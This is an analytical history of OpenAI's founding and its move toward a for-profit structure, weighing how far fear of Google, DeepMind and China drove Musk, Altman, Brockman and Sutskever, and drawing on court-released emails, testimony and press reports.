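DeepMind's accounts for 2013 make this story more plausible. They list Nosek as a director and say he resigned on 24 January 2014, two days before Google confirmed the deal. A director would have known about the sale early and could have reached Hassabis easily, which may be how Musk heard of it. The accounts don't confirm the bid, though. Two other directors, Jaan Tallinn and Bart Swanson, resigned on the same day, so Nosek's departure looks like an ordinary consequence of the change of owner rather than a protest.

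Musk's complaint also contains dating errors that should make readers cautious. It calls Page chief executive of Alphabet when discussing 2012 and 2013, but Google created Alphabet only in 2015, and it lists AlphaZero, a 2017 program, among DeepMind's "initial developments". Some of the complaint is secondhand. Musk repeated a press story that an investor, after meeting Hassabis, had said the best thing he could have done for humanity was to shoot Hassabis. The account of the dinners Musk held after the sale, to discuss "ways to counter Google and promote AI safety", is in quotation marks and refers to him in the third person, so it evidently comes from something published about him. Press accounts and the complaint may therefore agree because they share a source, who could well be Musk.

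Musk's explanation for trying to stop Google from buying DeepMind changed somewhat between filings. In the 2024 complaint, he emphasized that Page took the dangers lightly and that Google might hide DeepMind's work. In another complaint, which appears in HackerNoon's *Musk*, he introduced the episode with his dislike of closed technology, and pointed out that SpaceX holds almost no patents and that Tesla opened its patents to the public. In that passage he wrote only that he "tried to stop the sale", and did not mention Nosek or raising money. Both reasons could be true, but the second suited a lawsuit about whether OpenAI had broken a promise to be open.

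Even if every detail is right, we can't infer Musk's motive from the bid alone. He may have wanted to keep DeepMind from Google, or he may have wanted to own one of the best AI laboratories in the world. It would help to know his plans for DeepMind, especially whether he meant to slow its work down, but the complaint doesn't describe them.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk's worry about Google was partly about Page, who had been his friend. In his 2024 complaint, Musk described a "passionate exchange" with Page in 2013, in which he warned that AI might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or even extinct. Page replied that this would merely be the next stage of evolution, and accused Musk of favoring his own species over intelligent machines. Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

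At the trial in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's origin to this argument. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," he told the jury, according to Roytburg (2026), *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called the story "oft-told", but it had changed by then. Roytburg dates the conversation in the testimony to 2015 and has Page predicting that AI would bring utopia. In the fullest quotation of the testimony, in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived.

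The date of the quarrel matters more than the exact insult, because a quarrel in 2013 could help explain why Musk tried to stop the sale of DeepMind a few months later. A quarrel in 2015 would be too late to explain that, but would fit better with the founding of OpenAI at the end of that year. Musk may have combined several arguments into one, since he also wrote that he frequently raised the subject with Page and gave the 2013 exchange only as an example. That would explain the conflicting accounts without anyone having lied, but "the reason OpenAI exists" would then be a summary of a long disagreement rather than a memory of one conversation.

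All of these versions come from Musk, who gave them while suing the company whose origin he was explaining. The views he attributes to Page differ more than they first seem to. Someone can think that digital minds would be worthy successors to humanity, and also expect AI to make human life much better, without being indifferent to whether people die. Page might accept "the next stage of evolution" as a fair account of his view and reject "fine so long as AI survives". None of the views Musk attributes to him amounts to race reasoning either, because someone who expects AI to bring utopia can justify building it without pointing to a dangerous rival.

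By Musk's account, his friendship with Page survived their disagreement about whether machines might replace people, but apparently ended when OpenAI recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified of the Google AI genius* quotes his September 2025 deposition, in which he said under oath that Page stopped speaking to him after OpenAI hired Sutskever. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that he said the same at the trial. Page and Hassabis had tried hard to keep Sutskever.

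### How DeepMind became the rival

By 2015 Google looked almost unbeatable from the outside. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that Google then had all the money, all the computers and all the talent. He was exaggerating in retrospect, but Altman's email to Musk of 25 May 2015, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, shows the same concern at the time. Altman thought that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". This is race reasoning, at least in outline, and it includes the idea of a worse rival, which Legg had left out.

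On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's public launch, Hassabis emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket. He then told Musk that publishing AI openly would not solve the safety problem. He wrote that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to an essay making that case and asked for Musk's counterarguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the email from the court file.

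Hassabis had a competitor's reasons to dislike OpenAI's openness, but his criticism, made in a private email, was about safety. Each side now thought the other was taking the more dangerous path. Hassabis did not argue that DeepMind should therefore hurry, so the email isn't race reasoning. It was also written too late to explain DeepMind's founding or its sale.

The fear of Hassabis himself became more explicit later. In September 2017, during a fight over who would control OpenAI, Sutskever wrote to Musk that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship." Tom's Hardware attributed those words to Musk in a passage about emails from 2016, which makes the warning seem to date from within months of OpenAI's founding.

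DeepMind's founding shows that people could decide to build AGI, while believing it might kill everyone, without a particular rival to justify the decision. The fear of DeepMind in 2015 may still have been sincere, because Hassabis and Legg had entered a nearly empty field, whereas Altman and Musk were looking at a well-funded laboratory inside one of the richest companies in the world. But Altman and Musk may also have had the kind of ambition that was enough to start DeepMind.

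## The founding of OpenAI in 2015

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman sent Musk a short email making the case for a new AI laboratory. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the court file. As far as the published record shows, nobody had yet hired a researcher, promised any money or registered a company. The email is the closest any founder came to writing down an argument for OpenAI before it was founded.

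### Altman's argument of 25 May

Altman had been considering whether anyone could "stop humanity from developing AI", and he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He asked Musk whether Y Combinator, the startup investment firm that Altman ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He expected to recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the researchers would earn startup-like rewards if they succeeded, and the project would "aggressively support all regulation".

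Altman gave no reasons for any of these steps. Probably nobody could keep all of humanity from ever building AI, but the narrower question for someone who fears Google is whether anybody could slow the company down or make it more careful. Altman had seemed to think so a few months earlier. In the second of two blog posts on machine intelligence, published in early 2015, he asked governments to monitor the companies working on it, require safeguards and pay for safety research. He expected a well-funded group, probably involving US companies, to build superhuman machine intelligence, which he thought was "probably still decades away". A few large American companies and decades of warning would be very favorable conditions for regulation. Altman may have lost faith in regulation by May, but he didn't say so, and he was still promising to support it.

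Altman also didn't explain why Google would be worse than anyone else. Musk hardly needed an explanation, since he had already tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind and had quarreled with Page over whether machines should replace people. When the emails came out in 2024, Nando de Freitas, a researcher who had reported to Hassabis at DeepMind, called most of what OpenAI's founders had written about the company "absolute rubbish" and said "We were simply scientists," according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He is no more neutral than Musk, but the published emails from 2015 contain no evidence that DeepMind had behaved badly. The founders mostly objected to one company controlling AGI, and that objection would apply to any winner, including a project at Y Combinator.

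The biggest leap in Altman's reasoning is from "someone other than Google" to his own firm. A university, a government or an international body would also have fit that description. The original Manhattan Project was a US government program, so his comparison, if anything, suggested a government project. He also needed to show that a newcomer had a decent chance of winning, because a laboratory that loses the race doesn't keep AGI away from Google.

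A losing laboratory could even do harm by making Google hurry. Suppose that the chance of disaster is g if Google builds AGI first and n if the newcomer does, and that the newcomer has a probability q of winning. Suppose also that competition adds h to the chance of disaster whoever wins, because both sides take less care. Without the newcomer the risk is simply g. With the newcomer it is:

risk = (1 − q)(g + h) + q(n + h) = g − q(g − n) + h

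The newcomer therefore helps only if q(g − n) is greater than h. If, for illustration, g is 30%, n is 20% and q is 20%, then q(g − n) is 0.2 × 0.1, or two percentage points. A laboratory a good deal safer than Google would still make the world more dangerous if the rivalry added more than that to the risk. Altman didn't estimate any of these quantities in his email, and nobody else tried to in that year's published correspondence. He also didn't mention that a second project might speed up the first.

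### What Altman and Brockman already wanted

Altman was interested in AI long before he wrote to Musk about Google, and had been a student in Stanford's AI laboratory. In a 2014 blog post titled "AI", he recalled telling a friend that AI was the technology trend the friend was probably ignoring. Like an investor weighing a long shot, he thought AI probably wouldn't work, but that AGI would be "the biggest development in technology ever" if it did.

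His two posts of early 2015 were much darker. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", though he also thought it could solve many of humanity's serious problems. He did not single out Google or any other company as a danger. He considered one form of race reasoning, the worry that regulation would slow down the United States and let somebody else get there first, but dismissed it because he thought a little regulation was unlikely to overcome the "huge head start" of US companies. By late May, Google had become his reason for wanting to build AI.

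He could have changed his mind between the posts and the email. He was also writing for different audiences, since the posts were for the general public and the email was for a wealthy man who already feared Google.

Brockman seems to have needed even less persuading. He was chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and was thinking of leaving. In *My path to OpenAI*, he recalls that he could imagine happily spending the rest of his life on only one problem, "moving humanity to safe human-level AI". Stripe's chief executive sent him to Altman for career advice, and by June 2015 Brockman was planning to start an AI company. He wrote this account afterwards and had a reason not to mention rivals, because he wanted researchers to see OpenAI as neutral. Still, he describes being drawn to the problem itself, and he had chosen it before he had a laboratory or a side in any race.

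### From the June plan to the first job offers

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a five-point plan, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces with three names blacked out. The laboratory would aim "to create the first general AI" and use it to give individuals more power. Altman wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world. Altman proposed himself, Musk and three others, whom The Verge's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), identifies as Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

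This plan does not mention Google, though the word "first" implies a race. Altman thought a "distributed" future, in which individuals could use AI, seemed the safest. But he was proposing to let five rich men, including himself, make the hardest decisions about AGI. He may have trusted those five more than he trusted Google, which is reasonable, but then his argument depended on who they were, and he didn't explain why the world should trust them.

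Altman's fifth point concerned a public letter calling for regulation, which he and Musk had apparently discussed. He advised waiting "for this to get going" before releasing the letter. He could then present it as an idea that had come to them now that they were building AI themselves, and he suspected that more people would support it by then. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

This is the best evidence from 2015 on whether the founders seriously considered alternatives to building AI. Altman had an alternative, a letter calling for regulation, but put it second to starting a laboratory. He had already argued for regulation on his blog, so he was not hiding his views, and the letter might well have carried more weight coming from people who were building AI. But regulation would also have bound Google, which was years ahead. If Altman mainly wanted protection from Google, he had good reason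 to send the letter at once rather than wait for a laboratory that didn't exist yet.

The founders met over dinner in August. Brockman later wrote that OpenAI was then "just an idea" and that everyone had brought their own ideas. He wrote that Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision" of building safe AI for humanity's benefit. Brockman and Altman began recruiting a team afterward.

According to The Verge's account of the exhibit, Altman suggested in October that Musk begin with a $100 million commitment and asked whether he could add $30 million over the next five years. Altman hoped to sign up Gates the following week, but doubted that Zuckerberg would contribute, because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. Zuckerberg had at least been considered as a donor, which is hard to reconcile with a general fear of corporate AI. Altman also proposed a safety board, with himself and Musk as its first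 members, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk wanted to settle governance first, because he did not want to fund something that went "in what turns out to be the wrong direction".

Musk wrote about DeepMind more openly in November, when he and Altman were discussing names for the laboratory. He suggested "Freemind", to convey that digital intelligence would be available to everyone, "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He promised the laboratory as much of his time as would be useful, even if that left less for SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". He also decided he would have to admit publicly how involved he was, which he expected to shock many people.

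On 20 November Altman told Musk that the laboratory would be a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, and that its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk wanted it to be independent of Y Combinator. The other two founders worried about Musk himself. In a text exchange with Brockman on 21 November, now Defense Exhibit 508 in the court file, Sutskever wrote that "since he'll be bankrolling it it'll be hard to stop it". The fear that one powerful man would control the project therefore applied to Musk as well as Hassabis from the start.

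By 22 November, Brockman had begun sending official job offers with a salary of $175,000 and a small stake in the startups Y Combinator funded. These offers are the first dated commitment of money and people in the published emails, about six months after Altman first mentioned Google to Musk.

That day Brockman also sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. He hoped OpenAI could "enter the field as a neutral group" and shift the conversation toward humanity winning rather than any one company. He added in parentheses that this was the best way to establish OpenAI as a leading research institution, which made neutrality a way to recruit as well as an ideal for him.

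Musk approved of the draft but thought the funding figure was too low. He replied that OpenAI needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing a funding commitment of $1 billion. "This is real," he wrote, and he promised to cover whatever the other donors did not. Musk therefore based the figure on rivals' spending rather than on what the research would cost. OpenAI's tax return for 2016 lists total revenue of around $13 million, and Musk eventually gave somewhere around $40 million. His promise is weaker evidence of fear because nobody made him keep it.

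### Eleven December

OpenAI became a legal entity on 8 December. Musk and Altman spent part of that morning rewriting the opening paragraphs of the announcement, which Musk considered "super important". He told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and he wasn't sure Brockman understood this.

At 11:30 a.m. on 11 December, two hours before the announcement was due, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He claimed that DeepMind's people were cornering researchers at NIPS, the field's main annual conference, and asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes, and offered to phone anyone who was wavering. Altman replied that Sutskever had given his word. An hour after his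 first message, he reported that staff were saying things like "bring on the deepmind offers".

The following day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers, as Brockman told Musk in a February 2016 email. According to the email, Wojciech Zaremba had turned down a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year, so he gave up a lot of money to join OpenAI. DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000, which he thought he could easily raise to $300,000. He gave up little or nothing, since OpenAI gave him $275,000 and a stake in Y Combinator's startups.

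The pay rise shows that the founders reacted quickly to DeepMind, but any employer would have done the same to keep its staff. It is more interesting because, if what Altman had heard about DeepMind was right, OpenAI had started a bidding war for researchers before it had announced its existence. Altman's argument in May had ignored this kind of escalation, though a bidding war doesn't prove that either laboratory got to AGI any sooner.

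### What became of Google in the announcement

In its public announcement that afternoon, OpenAI described itself as a nonprofit research company that would "freely collaborate with others across many institutions" and expected to work with companies (OpenAI, 2015). It named no rival. The table compares what the founders wrote to one another with what they published.

| Subject | In private, 2015 | In the announcement |
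|---|---|---|
| Goal | "to create the first general AI" (Altman, June) | to "advance digital intelligence" in the way likeliest to benefit humanity |
| Rivals | Google, Facebook and DeepMind, by name | None by name |
| Control of AI | Not "concentrated in the hands of the few" (Altman's draft, 8 December) | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
| Pay | "low compared to what others will offer" (both drafts) | "the work is difficult" |
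| Sharing research | A continuing discussion about what to open-source (Altman, June) | Researchers "strongly encouraged to publish", and any patents shared with the world |
| Regulation | A public letter, once the laboratory was under way | Not mentioned |

As late as 8 December, the drafts alluded to somebody who might hoard AI. Musk warned in his version against power that was "overly concentrated", and Altman mentioned "the few" in his. Both phrases were gone by the 11th. All that remained of the May argument was a sentence saying that when human-level AI comes within reach, it will be important to have a leading institution that can put a good outcome for everyone "over its own self-interest". This implied that other institutions might not do so, but it didn't name them.

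The word "safely" in the table comes from *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), a copy of the founding statement posted the same day by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. OpenAI's own page now reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", without that word. One missing word is weak evidence for any larger conclusion, but a company's website is evidently not a reliable source for its founding statement.

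The founders left their fear of Google out of OpenAI's public announcement, but a few hours later Musk put a version of it in his private welcome to the new staff. He told them they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well" but had right on their side. So in 2015 the founders used race reasoning in private but not with outsiders. This counts against the suspicion that it was only public relations, since the announcement was the obvious place to use it if they had invented it to justify themselves to the public.

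Google's omission is weaker evidence than it might be, though, because the founders had practical reasons for it. OpenAI wanted to hire people from Google and collaborate with those who stayed, and publicly calling their employer a danger to humanity would have made that harder. Altman could also have used the threat from Google to quiet his own doubts without mentioning it to the public.

### Sutskever's answer on openness

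On 2 January 2016, Hassabis emailed Musk a warning about OpenAI's openness and linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex. The exchange in Internal Tech Emails shows that Musk forwarded the email to the other founders that morning and that Sutskever answered within the hour.

Sutskever summarized the essay fairly. It concerns a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this can happen, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI and let it take off.

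He didn't dispute any of this, and proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk's full reply, five minutes later, was "Yup".

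This is a sensible answer to the essay, but it creates a problem for the 2015 argument. Altman had called a distributed future the safest, and Musk had wanted to name the laboratory for its openness. If OpenAI meant to keep its most powerful science to itself, outsiders would have to trust its founders much as they would have had to trust Google's. OpenAI might share the benefits more generously, but Google might do that too. Nobody in the exchange addressed the broader worry that OpenAI, whether open or closed, might lead everyone to develop AI faster.

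The founders did not keep the plan entirely secret. In March 2016, Brockman cleared with Musk a statement to a Wired fact checker that OpenAI might not immediately share "a potentially dangerous technology". The recruiting motive stayed private until the lawsuit. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI published the January exchange in March 2024, it used the emails to argue that Musk had agreed to withhold some of the science.

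### How the founders explained it afterward

Musk has been fairly consistent about why he helped found OpenAI. In April 2016 he drafted a reply to a New York Times reporter who had asked about Zuckerberg calling his fears "hysterical". He wrote that a powerful technology can do good or harm, so it was wise to make sure no one company or person controlled AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." Fortune (2026) reports that ten years later he told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and traced the company to Page's insult. His published emails from 2015 mention Google, Facebook and DeepMind but not Page, so they are better evidence that he feared concentrated control than that the insult led to OpenAI.

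Altman testified that "part of the reason" for starting OpenAI was a belief that no one person should control AGI. This is vaguer than what he wrote in 2015, when his May email was about a company, Google, and his June plan gave control to a group of five. By 2026 he was defending himself against a former partner whom he accused of wanting sole control, so the phrase "no one person" had become more useful to him. His proposal for a safety board suggests he held a similar view early on, but the phrase leaves out Google, the rival he was first concerned with.

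According to AI Directory, a site that summarizes AI news, Brockman testified that Musk brought up Hassabis "many, many times," was "fixated" on him, and once asked at a dinner, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" This testimony makes fear of Hassabis sound like Musk's private obsession. But in September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever had written to Musk that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. Brockman may have agreed with Musk then and still found him excessive, or he may have gone along with him to avoid losing a donor. Either way, Brockman had less reason to admit to the fear as a defendant in 2026 than as a junior partner in 2017.

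Sutskever's share in that 2017 email is the clearest statement of his own fear, and he wrote it almost two years after the founding.

### A verdict on each founder

The evidence that fear of a rival led to the decision to build is strongest for Musk. He had tried to keep DeepMind from Google well before he funded OpenAI, and he raised the subject with Altman when he had nothing to gain by it, since he was a sought-after funder who needed no one else's money. Digitpatrox quotes a later email in which he called a pre-founding dinner with Hassabis "extremely alarming". He also gave the project substantial money, some time and his name. The money was a small sacrifice for a man of his wealth, though, and wanting a laboratory of his own would explain most of his conduct. His insistence on settling governance before he paid fits both motives. But a man who wanted only a laboratory had little reason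 to keep returning to one competitor in private. Fear was probably a real motive for him, and quite possibly the main one.

Altman wrote the clearest piece of race reasoning in the record before OpenAI was founded, but it is weak evidence about why he founded it. He had thought of AGI as the biggest thing in technology since at least 2014. In anything published so far, he first gave Google as the reason to build AI when he wrote to the potential donor most likely to agree. He postponed the letter on regulation, and he gave up nothing obvious in 2015, since he kept his job and proposed to house the laboratory in his own firm. In the May email, he first questioned whether humanity should be building AI at all, then decided that nobody could stop it, and ended by asking to build it himself. That order fits an honest man reasoning his way to an unwelcome conclusion, but it also fits a man who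 wanted to build AI and needed to get past his doubts. His earlier enthusiasm makes the second reading somewhat more likely. His fear of AI itself looks sincere on either reading.

Brockman's motives are easier to judge, since fairly idealistic ambition is enough to explain what he did. He wanted to work on human-level AI before he was involved in OpenAI, and he was ready to start a company to do it. In November he was asking for a neutral tone. The published record contains no sign that he feared Google in 2015, and the attraction of the problem better explains why he left Stripe.

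Too little of Sutskever's writing from 2015 is available to show whether fear of Google motivated him. He gave up more than most to join OpenAI, because Google, then his employer, fought hard to keep him. Either fear of Google or the chance to direct a laboratory's research could explain his choice. When Musk warned in February 2016 that DeepMind's odds of success were rising every year, Sutskever replied with a calm list of the technical problems still to solve and didn't mention DeepMind. His reply suggests he may not have been much worried about the competition, though an omission in one email is weak evidence.

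The four men needed one another, so their motives can't be treated as separate, additive causes of OpenAI's founding. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a February 2023 text in which Altman told Musk that OpenAI would not have happened without him. Altman was trying to placate an angry former partner and may have been flattering him. But Musk's money, name and phone calls to wavering recruits all mattered in 2015. If Altman was right, Musk's fear of Google helped create OpenAI, though Altman and Brockman would probably have tried to build something even without that fear.

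## OpenAI's turn toward profit, 2016 to 2019

OpenAI's founders had cited rivals as a reason to start a laboratory, and after it launched in December 2015 they kept citing them when they asked one another for money, computers or control. Their motives are somewhat easier to judge in these later emails, because it is usually clear what the writer wanted and who would benefit.

### Paying more to beat DeepMind

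On 19 February 2016 Musk told the other founders that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" was growing every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted them to hire the best people in the world and to achieve something within six to nine months that would make talented researchers take notice. In the same email, which OpenAI published in December 2024, he wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", so his warnings about DeepMind may have been gloomier than his real opinion.

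Two days later Brockman asked for advice on pay. OpenAI was offering new recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000, and he wasn't sure that was enough. Andrew Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and was uneasy about taking such a large cut. Ian Goodfellow was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock each year at Google, and Brockman expected Google to fight for him. Musk replied just after midnight on 22 February, "Let's go higher." Without the best people, he wrote, "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

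Musk probably meant this. Brockman had asked about salaries and had mentioned DeepMind only as another employer, so he had not invited an outburst about who would rule the world. Musk was also arguing for spending that he would largely pay for himself. His fear seems to have settled the question for Brockman, who had been undecided. But it also pushed OpenAI further into the bidding war that had begun in December, and a founder who simply wanted to win would have raised the offers too.

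### From computers to a company

In February 2016 Sutskever thought that OpenAI mainly needed good researchers. He told Musk that massive computer clusters helped but "play a less important role" than ideas. By the summer of 2017 he thought that OpenAI's prospects depended on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

He explained why in an update to Musk on 12 June 2017. A university had once been able to compete with Google because a big cluster only let a laboratory run more experiments at once, which he thought contributed little to progress. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, and he estimated that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a competitive video game, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs (the graphics chips used to train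 AI) within a month or two. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the least expensive way to keep computing power from holding them back.

Sutskever sent a fuller plan on 12 July, under the subject line "The business of building AGI". He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, spending up to $12 million on equipment and $5–6 million on running costs over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he believed that OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. Donors could probably have covered the first year, but the later costs called for a different kind of organization. OpenAI would face those costs only if it meant to build AGI itself.

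Google appears in this plan mostly as a measure of scale. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of the company's AI groups, had around 100,000 GPUs, and he hoped a new chip would put OpenAI on an almost equal footing with Google. But he also wanted to "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the chips of a startup called Cerebras. A counterweight to Google would need far less than that. Sutskever could have argued that parity is worthless if the first AGI decides everything, but he didn't, and he didn't call Google dangerous either. He described the prize as a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

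On 13 July 2017 Brockman and Musk discussed a merger with Cerebras, and then OpenAI's legal form. Brockman told Zilis that evening that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons", which Brockman did not list. Musk had already suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit in November 2015, because he thought the planned mix of salary and Y Combinator stock would muddy the staff's incentives. On 20 July Sutskever sent Musk another update, which listed "Designing the for-profit structure" first among upcoming work.

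### China as "another reason"

At 3:34 the morning after that update, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. He added, "Maybe another reason to change course."

This is the clearest recorded case of a founder adding a rival to the reasons for a decision already under way. The three men had agreed eight days earlier that the nonprofit might no longer suit them, and Sutskever already had the new structure on his list of tasks. Musk called China "another" reason, so he knew he had others, and he introduced it with "Maybe". The three men would almost certainly have gone on designing the company if the Times had never run the article.

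Becoming a for-profit was also a poor response to the threat Musk described. He was worried that China would get hold of OpenAI's work, but OpenAI was then publishing most of its research, so anyone in China could read it. Somebody mainly worried about that would publish less, improve security or go to the government. A company might find it easier than a charity to keep secrets and pay for security, but Musk didn't say so. His phrase "change course" could have meant publishing less, though Brockman took it to mean changing the legal form. Brockman replied "100% agreed" and proposed that OpenAI be a research nonprofit through the end of 2017, then a for-profit that would also make hardware from 2018, and finally a "Government project (when: ??)". The worry about China is a reason for the government project, the only step Brockman couldn't date.

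Outside the blacked-out passages, China does not come up again in the emails that OpenAI and the court released in 2024 before the company changed its structure in March 2019. If fear of Chinese espionage had motivated the restructuring, a founder would presumably have mentioned it again when the restructuring stalled.

China could not have been why the founders began planning a company, because Musk raised it too late and only as an additional reason. Competition with Google is a more likely explanation, since Sutskever had already compared OpenAI's needs with Google's computers in June and July. The dates don't completely rule out China as an influence, because nobody took a legal step toward the for-profit until September. Nor does this evidence show that Musk was insincere, since people leaning toward a decision often notice further reasons for it, some of them good.

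On 11 August OpenAI's program beat top human players at the one-on-one version of Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step, and that "This is the triggering event." He was reacting to OpenAI's own success, whereas somebody building out of fear would more naturally speed up after DeepMind succeeded. The win was not much of a surprise, since Brockman and Musk had planned the announcement in July and Sutskever had expected to beat all human players within about a month. The victory made it a good time to found a company because it would impress investors and recruits.

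### Who would be the dictator?

The founders spent the next six weeks arguing over control. On 28 August, Zilis passed Brockman and Sutskever's concerns on to Musk. They would accept Musk having a great deal of power for two or three years, but they wanted an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied within minutes that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

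Musk then asked for more than half of the equity. On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. Musk took the first legal step toward a for-profit two days later, when his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) as OpenAI's proposed new form.

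Sutskever and Brockman broke with Musk in their email of 20 September. They shared his fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis, and argued that it therefore made no sense to set up "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI. They answered that the negotiation had shown how much absolute control mattered to him, and pointed out that he had insisted on being chief executive while saying he hated the job.

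This is a better argument than Altman's of May 2015, because Sutskever and Brockman examined the alternative to Google and found the same danger in it. If Musk might become a dictator too, beating Hassabis would reduce the risk much less, and might not justify the extra risk from racing him. They didn't take the argument that far, objecting only to how Musk would control the project, and they still wanted to build AGI.

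Their email may also have had ordinary motives, such as reluctance to hand a company to a difficult boss. The two men had been close to accepting Musk's terms the day before. They admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had been ready to set aside the question of control while Altman held firm. Still, they risked losing their main donor by raising it, and Musk did tell them that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they made a firm commitment to stay. That risk makes their fear of one-man control more credible.

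By 22 September Sutskever, Brockman and Altman had all told Zilis that they would keep the nonprofit. Google still had the computing power it had in July, and China's plan had not changed, so any need for a for-profit to compete with them remained. But Musk evidently preferred having no for-profit to having one he didn't control, and the others would not accept his control. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis later told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk might reconsider a for-profit, but only after six to nine months, partly so that he could concentrate on producing Tesla's Model 3. If this account, written during the lawsuit, is accurate, he thought the race against Google could wait several months.

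### What Brockman wrote to himself

Brockman's journal is the best private evidence of what the founders wanted from a for-profit. Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that Brockman has kept a journal since 2010, typing it on his laptop to work through decisions. When OpenAI's lawyer asked who he wrote it for, he answered, "Myself." Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages, but the public has seen only a few passages.

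The best-known passage describes what Brockman called at the trial "a fork in the road". The founders could let Musk take total control, or go ahead and raise money as a for-profit without giving it to him. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," Brockman wrote, and he asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He went on to ask, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

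Reporters disagree about when Brockman wrote this entry. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) dates it to 21 August 2018. That is almost certainly a mistake, because Musk had left OpenAI's board six months earlier and there was no longer anything to get out from. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) and Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses co-founder on billions in OpenAI trial* (2026) both put it in 2017. August 2017 would fit the choice Brockman described. But Atkins (2026), in *What Will Take Me To $1B?*, wrote that the entry came just days after Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which suggests he wrote it in the autumn.

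The month in which Brockman wrote the quoted lines matters a good deal for judging his honesty. If he wrote them in August, he was thinking about his share of a company that Musk himself was trying to set up. If he wrote them in the autumn, he had just reassured Musk that there would be no such company. The month matters less for judging the role of rivals, because in either case he was weighing Musk's leadership and his own wealth, and the lines do not mention Google.

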